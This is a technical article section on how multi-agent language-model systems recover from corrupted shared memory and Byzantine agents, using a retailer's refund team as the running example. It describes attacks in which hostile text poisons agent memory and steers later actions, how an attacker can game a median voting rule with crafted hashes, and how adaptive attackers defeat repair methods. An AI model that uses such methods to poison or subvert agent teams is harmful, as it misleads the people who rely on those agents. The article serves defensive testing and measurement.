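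The controllers' protocol state needs only a round number, the votes received and the hash of the current store version. A hash is a fixed-length number computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the hash. Hashes form a finite set, so the multivalued protocol can handle them. A program can also compare two hashes without understanding the text. He and Yu, in their work on belief replication, call it impractical to force language-model agents into identical states. Hashes avoid this problem if the agents vote on one existing text instead of each writing its own.

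All of the protocols in the table require transient faults to stop for a while. Dolev and colleagues, in their 2025 work on replicated state machines, allow some to continue. Their nodes first agree on a complete list of proposals, so that every honest node applies the same rule to the same list. With seven nodes, they adopt any value that appears at least four times, and otherwise take the median. According to the paper's main theorem, the system tolerates two Byzantine nodes plus one honest node whose state has just been corrupted. Some passages give a stricter limit that would rule out the extra fault, but counting the votes supports the theorem in this case. If the four undamaged nodes propose version 12, the other three cannot outvote them. If faults corrupt two honest nodes and both propose version 9, the two Byzantine nodes can add their votes, and version 9 wins by four to three.

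The median rule was designed for quantities such as prices but is unsafe for hashes. Suppose two honest controllers propose one hash and three propose another. The attacker can make small changes to a hostile text until its hash falls numerically between the two, then propose that hash twice. No hash has four of the seven votes, and the median rule selects the attacker's hash, which an intrusion-tolerant protocol would never adopt.

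Compromise may also spread beyond two agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that classical Byzantine protocols assume a fixed number of faulty agents, while infections can spread between agents. Self-stabilizing protocols partly address this problem because they treat a period with too many faulty agents as another transient fault. The honest controllers can agree again once the number of faulty agents falls back to two. But the protocol does not clean infected agents, so someone else has to reduce their number.

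### Agreeing on a hash of a false text

Suppose version 12 contains the wrong 90-day refund rule. After a transient fault, the five honest controllers return to the same round and agree on the same hash, and the stored file matches it. The protocol state has fully recovered, but the stored refund policy is still wrong. If the fault instead destroyed every copy of a correct version, the controllers could agree on its hash but could not rebuild the text from it.

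Xu, Ounis and colleagues distinguish four things a committee of agents might guarantee. These are that the honest agents hold the same hash, that enough agents have signed it, that the committed reasoning is close in meaning to that of the honest agents who back it, and that the verdict is the one most of the honest agents supported. In the tie-break attack they found in their own protocol, the first three held but the fourth did not. Even the fourth would not help a refund team if most of its honest agents believed the 90-day rule.

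*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) proves that no rule based only on votes and signatures can guarantee a true result. For example, agents at two retailers could cast identical signed votes for the same store version, even though one retailer's written policy gives 30 days and the other's gives 90. A rule that uses only the votes must treat both cases alike, so it is wrong in one of them. To do better, it needs a program that can check the answer, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a justified limit on how many honest agents make the same mistake.

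For that last option, He and Yu give three conditions on the quorum q in a group of N agents with f Byzantine members:

- q > f + e, so that a false version cannot pass
- 2q > N + f, so that two conflicting versions cannot both pass
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a true version can pass

Here, e is the largest number of honest agents that wrongly endorse the same false version, and u is the number of honest agents that reject a true version, abstain or answer too late.

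With seven agents, two of them Byzantine, the second condition requires a quorum of at least five and the third allows at most five, so the quorum must be five and u must be zero. The first condition then limits e to two. If three honest agents have read the false 90-day rule, they and the two Byzantine agents can certify it. If only two have read it, it gets at most four votes and fails. But if those two also reject the correct 30-day version and the Byzantine agents withhold their votes, that version gets only three votes and fails too. The team then can't certify either version until someone corrects the misled agents.

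Eleven agents with a quorum of seven could tolerate two Byzantine and two misled agents. This helps only if the number of misled agents stays at two, but that number would probably grow with the team if the agents share a store.

He and Yu propose estimating e and u from test cases with known answers. The estimates apply only to the models, prompts and sources tested, so they recommend repeating the tests about every 30 days and whenever the model changes. An attacker who can choose the cases may pick ones on which many agents fail together, and an average over ordinary cases would hide these joint failures.

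The retailer can avoid relying on such estimates for the refund period. Each honest controller can read the number of days from a separate field and refuse to vote for any version that differs from the written policy. This reduces e to zero for that field, regardless of what the language models output. The check can't protect prose that has no official record to compare it with.

### Existing tests with language-model agents

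As of December 2026, no published system of language-model agents appears to have been proved to recover from arbitrarily corrupted state while some agents stay Byzantine, or tested for it.

MeshHeal, by Chen and colleagues, comes closest to addressing recovery. Its controllers estimate how far away the nearest agent with each ability is, and keep correcting them using their neighbours' estimates. Conventional code can restore the correct estimates if the network stays fixed and updates arrive reliably. Language models judge the quality of the work. But Chen and colleagues study only agents that follow the protocol but do poor work, and leave other failures for later. A faulty controller could presumably draw tasks to itself by falsely claiming to have every ability.

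Most experiments on Byzantine agents do not test recovery from corrupted state. Berdoz and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Jo and Park added hostile agents to a team but did not first corrupt the honest agents' records. Jo and Park also assume that message delays have a known limit and that honest agents follow the protocol faithfully.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams solving school mathematics problems held up with as many as six malicious agents out of seven. This does not overturn the classical limit of one third. With six malicious agents, only one honest agent remains, so it has no other honest agent to disagree with. It can check an answer by solving the problem, but it could not work out a retailer's refund period that way.

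In their survey, Ding and colleagues describe a protocol in which agents vote on which entries to forget from a shared memory and confirm the result by Byzantine consensus. Such a vote could remove the 90-day sentence even if two agents objected. But none of the systems they reviewed can trace every shared and derived copy of what a permission allowed once that permission is withdrawn, so the case notes based on the sentence could remain after the vote.

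## Testing whether the team has recovered

A week of correct decisions after a repair may only mean that no late claims arrived. To find out whether a recovery method works, the retailer has to damage the team's state on purpose, which engineers call fault injection, and compare the repaired team with an undamaged one on the same cases. The test should run in a copy of the system with a simulated bank and mailbox, so that no real refunds go out.

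### Injecting faults and comparing runs

1. Save all of the team's state. Run the team from that copy on a fixed set of cases, several times, because random sampling makes the results vary.
2. Restore the copy, inject one corruption and confirm that it is there.
3. Let the team work for a few days of simulated time, so that agents write notes and summaries based on the corruption.
4. Run the recovery method. If the method is supposed to find the corruption by itself, give it no hints.
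5. Start new sessions with new cases, and compare the results with clean runs on the same cases in the same order.

Each kind of state needs its own corruptions.

| State | Example of a corruption to inject |
|---|---|
| Context | A compacted history that has lost the instruction to ask a manager about late claims |
| Scratchpad | A delivery date marked as checked when no agent has checked it |
| Skill library | A skill for handling claims with a 90-day limit in one step |
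| Shared store | The 90-day sentence, alone or with a dozen case notes that cite it |
| Messages in transit | An approval that no agent sent |
| Record of outside effects | A missing entry for a refund that the bank has paid |

The tester also chooses how long the fault lasts. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a program that makes an agent's tools fail permanently, temporarily or on and off, and can repeat a schedule of faults exactly. For the refund team, the tester can write one false entry to test recovery from a transient fault, or have an agent write a new one every hour to test whether the team can cope with a Byzantine member.

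Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested agent teams on 100 tasks, comparing runs with a fault to matching clean runs. They dropped, delayed or altered messages between agents in the faulty runs, and passed messages in the clean runs through the same injection program unchanged. They excluded 318 of the 16,200 runs scheduled to receive a fault because those runs ended before the targeted message. They measured damage by how often a team failed with the fault when the matching clean run had succeeded, so as not to blame the fault for tasks the team could not do anyway.

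About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign of trouble. That share was 76% when a message arrived with part of its content missing. Teams arranged so that evidence had a second route to the deciding agent succeeded in 53% of the runs with faults, compared with about 3% for the other two arrangements, so the retailer has to test the arrangement it uses. These faults affected messages within one task, and the experiment did not test the repair of a persistent store.

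Testers can easily neglect to confirm that a fault happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the program that carries out an agent's actions by crashing it or cutting off replies at chosen moments. The records of 500 runs on each of two computers did not show whether replies had been lost or delayed as planned, so Xu had to run a new experiment that recorded each fault as it happened.

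Any change to an agent's memory can also do harm, even if it doesn't add an error, so *MemDoctor* (2026) compares each injected error in a single agent's memory with a control edit. False values raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points over the control. The increase was 68 points when the agent had no other evidence and 10 points when it did. A retailer that tests only the refund period, which agents can look up, would probably get a better result than one that also tests promises made by phone.

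Two more comparisons help interpret the result. Running the corrupted team without any recovery shows whether the corruption did harm. Running the recovery method on a clean copy shows what it changes when nothing is wrong. *StateWise*, which tested a single coding agent on 150 cases, shows why the second comparison is useful. The agent handled 80.7% correctly with a correct record in memory, 38.7% with a corrupted record, and 93.3% after the recovery method repaired the corrupted record. Because the repaired agent did better than the agent with correct memory, some of the gain probably came from the method's extra checks and not from recovery.

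When the researchers only removed the corrupted record, the agent handled 45.3% of the cases correctly. Removal cut unsafe actions from 42.7% to 9.3% of cases, but it did not restore the information the agent needed.

### Time, harm and lost memory

MeshHeal measures how long a team takes to isolate a degraded agent and to readmit it, but a test of the memory store has to time the whole recovery. Xu measures time from the start of the recovery procedure and counts only successful recoveries. The median by this measure was about one second on one computer and 0.3 seconds on the other. If the refund team stores a false rule on Monday night, notices it on Friday and repairs it in an hour, Xu's definition gives a recovery time of one hour, although agents were using the rule for most of the week. The retailer should start timing when the false rule is injected and stop when the team's decisions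 match those in the clean runs and continue to match until the test ends. It should report runs that never recover as failures, because leaving them out would make the average look better.

To measure the harm done in the meantime, the tester needs a record that the team cannot write to. Xu's simulated outside system kept its own list of completed actions, separate from the log of the program under test. Comparing the two lists reveals several kinds of error:

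- a repeated action, such as paying one refund twice;
- a lost action, which the program reports as done but which never happened;
- an orphaned action, which happened but has no final entry in the program's log.

In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full version of the program never repeated an action, while each simpler version did so in 117. Xu then switched off the step that checks the outside system after a crash. The program still repeated nothing, so a test that counted only repeated actions would have found no problem. But in all 100 trials where the program crashed just after acting, it could not determine whether the action had happened.

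Harm can also be low because the team has stopped working. In the *StateWise* experiment, asking for approval before each action eliminated unsafe actions, but the agent handled only 36% of cases correctly. The refund team could avoid every wrong payment by refusing all claims, so the test must include valid claims.

Measuring lost memory requires a list of true entries that should survive, made before the injection. A repair that wipes the store scores zero on PurgeBench because it deletes the true entries too. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), which tests a repair method on single agents and on a team, treats accuracy on harmless tasks as equally important to resistance to attacks. The retailer should check both that the listed entries survive and that the team still performs harmless tasks accurately, because an entry can remain in the store without any search returning it.

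### What MemSecBench's repair rate means

The July 2026 benchmark *MemSecBench* tracks hostile text from when it is first written to memory, through its consequences, to repair. Its 310 cases come from office work, daily life, coding and science, and each tests a single agent. The researchers ran every case on 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory systems and three language models.

A case begins with an ordinary task, such as reviewing a document, that exposes the agent to the hostile text. If the text's meaning enters memory, the researchers make two copies of the poisoned state. They give the agent one copy and a later task in which it could act on the text. They give it the other copy and ask it to check its memory against reliable files and correct only what is unsafe. They don't tell it which entry is hostile.

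| Checkpoint | Average pass rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes to memory | 91.1% | All cases |
| The hostile meaning is in memory | 84.2% | All cases |
| A later task retrieves it | 76.1% | All cases |
| The agent follows it | 53.7% | All cases |
| The attack succeeds from the first write to an outside effect | 50.3% | All cases |
| Repair removes or neutralises the hostile meaning | 86.3% | Successfully poisoned cases |
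| Repair keeps every required good memory | 62.5% | Successfully poisoned cases |
| Repair does both | 56.1% | Successfully poisoned cases |

Most failed repairs removed the poison but lost something useful with it. Reporting only the 86.3% would hide that damage.

The 56.1% is the plain average of the repair rates for 24 configurations. Pooling all 6,262 successfully poisoned cases gives a similar 54.6%. But the rates varied widely, from 21% to 93%, and both the lowest and the highest came from the memory system A-MEM. With GPT-5.5 as the model, A-MEM's repair rate was 93% in the agent program OpenClaw and 24% in Hermes. A retailer therefore cannot predict the rate for its own system from the average or from which memory product it uses.

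The repair rate leaves out the attacks that each configuration resisted, so the configurations are also not compared on exactly the same poisoned cases. The researchers ran each case once per configuration, so the results do not show how much a rate would vary across repeated runs. A language model judged nearly all the checkpoints, and it agreed with each of two human annotators on about 91% of a sample of 500 records.

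The repair rate measures only the final contents of memory, which is the largest gap for a test of recovery. The later task and the repair used separate copies of the poisoned state, so no agent worked on a task after the repair. An agent might still behave wrongly with a memory store that passes, or never retrieve a good entry that survives.

### Relapse after a correction

Suppose the manager writes to a deciding agent on Friday, "The limit is 30 days, not 90." The agent apologises and refuses the next late claim. On Monday the harness builds a new context without Friday's conversation. The manager never corrected the store, so a search still returns the 90-day sentence, and the agent approves a claim made on day 60.

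*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) found this kind of relapse in single agents whose memories held a hostile instruction about which tools to use. The researchers told the agents in writing to correct their behaviour, but the agents went back to the unwanted tool when a later task retrieved the stored instruction, even within the same conversation. Agents with clean or harmless memories did not choose that tool, which suggests that the stored instruction caused the relapse.

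Testing an agent straight after a correction shows very little about whether it has recovered. The test has to continue in later sessions, with the old conversations removed and the persistent memory kept. *StateWise* did this with 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing everything except the persistent memory between tasks. After a repair in the first task, the agent completed all three later tasks correctly and safely in 29 sequences, compared with 28 when the memory had been correct from the start.

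Later sessions can change the ranking of recovery methods. Wang and colleagues compared repairs on 150 failed tasks, then repeated the customer's last request with the repaired memory. They counted relapses only among the cases a method had first corrected, so the figures here combine the initial correction rate with the relapse rate. Tracing the faulty memories and rerunning selected steps corrected about 63% of the failures both times. Letting a model judge what to repair corrected about 68% both times, although it corrected fewer than tracing did at first. Rerunning every possible step corrected about 78% both times.

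Repeating the same request can still miss dormant entries like those Gao and colleagues tested. For example, a request repeated in July would not trigger an instruction to approve late claims in December. The retailer's test should therefore include related tasks, such as exchanges, damaged goods, replies to customers who ask about the policy, and claims with simulated dates throughout the year.

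A recovery test also needs enough sessions. In the MemoryDojo experiment, single agents with the memory system Graphiti acted on the planted text in 8% of later sessions. At that rate, a test with one later session would miss the planted text 92% of the time. If sessions were independent, reducing that to 5% would take 36 sessions.

The team also has to keep writing to memory during the test, as in normal use, because an agent can infer a deleted rule again from its logs. Wang and colleagues warn of this in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

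### What a number of successful runs can show

Call one complete cycle of injection, repair and later sessions a run. If the recovery method fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
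| 12 | 22% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A method that succeeds in 25 of 25 runs could still plausibly fail one time in ten. In 60 runs, a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 5% to about 8%. If the retailer claims a failure rate of at most 5%, seven failures in 60 runs would contradict the claim at the same level of confidence. One to six failures would neither confirm nor contradict it.

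These bounds apply to independent runs of the same kind. Sixty claims decided after one repair count as one run, because they all depend on the same repaired store. A random sample also contains few of the late claims that need testing. If one claim in 20 is late, 60 random claims include about three. Even if the team decides all three correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for late claims is still 63%.

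Repeating a few cases many times has the same weakness. If 60 runs consist of 12 corruptions tried five times each, and every repetition gives the same result, they provide only as much evidence as 12 runs, and the bound is 22%. In Xu's repeated experiment on lost and delayed replies, 100 paired trials gave a p-value of about 10^−19 for the advantage of the full program over the simplest one, but the trials came from only 12 cases. Counted by case, the full program did better in eight and equally well in four, and a simple sign test gives a p-value of about 0.008. Xu offers the second calculation only as an illustration, but it better reflects how much independent evidence there was. Zhou and colleagues accounted for this problem by grouping runs by task when they calculated their uncertainty ranges. Seeds need the same care, since runs that share a topic can behave almost like one observation.

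Even thousands of independent runs would not establish self-stabilization, which requires recovery from every starting state. Dijkstra's ring of four machines, each holding one of four numbers, has 256 states, so a program can check them all. A store with 300 true-or-false entries has about 2 × 10^90 states, too many to check, even before counting the many ways to word a falsehood. A sample of runs can estimate how often recovery fails, but only over the range of corruptions the tester drew from. If one corruption in 1,000 defeats the repair, 60 random runs have a 94% chance of missing it. No finite test can show closure either, because an entry may have no effect until after the test ends.

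The average is even less useful when there is an attacker, because the attacker chooses the corruption. Suppose again that one text in 1,000 defeats the repair. An attacker with a copy of the system who tries 3,000 different texts has about a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every time. Against that attacker, the failure rate is then close to 100%, not 0.1%. Attackers can also revise a text that fails instead of searching at random, as in the MemoryDojo experiment. Tests against attackers therefore need people or programs that know the recovery method and keep changing the attack to defeat it. If they fail, the retailer knows only that this amount of effort was not enough to defeat the recovery method.

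### Claims of recovery for the refund team

| Claim | Test that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The 90-day rule is gone from the stored state | After the repair, search every entry, summary, skill and saved context for the rule's meaning | Any text that still gives 90 days as the current limit |
| Agents decide claims correctly again | Give the team claims from before and after day 30, and compare it with matched clean runs | Clearly more errors than in the clean runs, on late or on valid claims |
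| The correction lasts | Carry only stored state into at least 36 new sessions, with related tasks and dates throughout the year | An agent uses the 90-day rule again |
| The repair kept useful memory | Check a list of true entries made before the injection, and run tasks that need them | A missing address or promise, or an entry that searches no longer return |
| Someone has accounted for every wrong payment | Compare the bank's records with the written policy and the manager's list | A wrong or repeated refund that is not on the list |
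| The team recovers within a day | Start the clock at the injection, and include runs that never recover | A run that takes longer than a day |
| Recovery fails at most 5% of the time for a stated range of corruptions | 60 independent runs from that range without a failure | Seven or more failures in 60 runs |
| The team recovers while two agents stay hostile | Let testers control two agents throughout, and corrupt the records of the others | The honest agents stall or adopt a false version |
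| The team withstands an attacker who adapts | Let testers who know the method revise their attacks over many rounds; success supports the claim only for that much effort | One attack that works repeatedly |
| The team recovers from any starting state | A proof, or a check of every state where the number is small enough; no sample is sufficient | One state from which the team does not recover |
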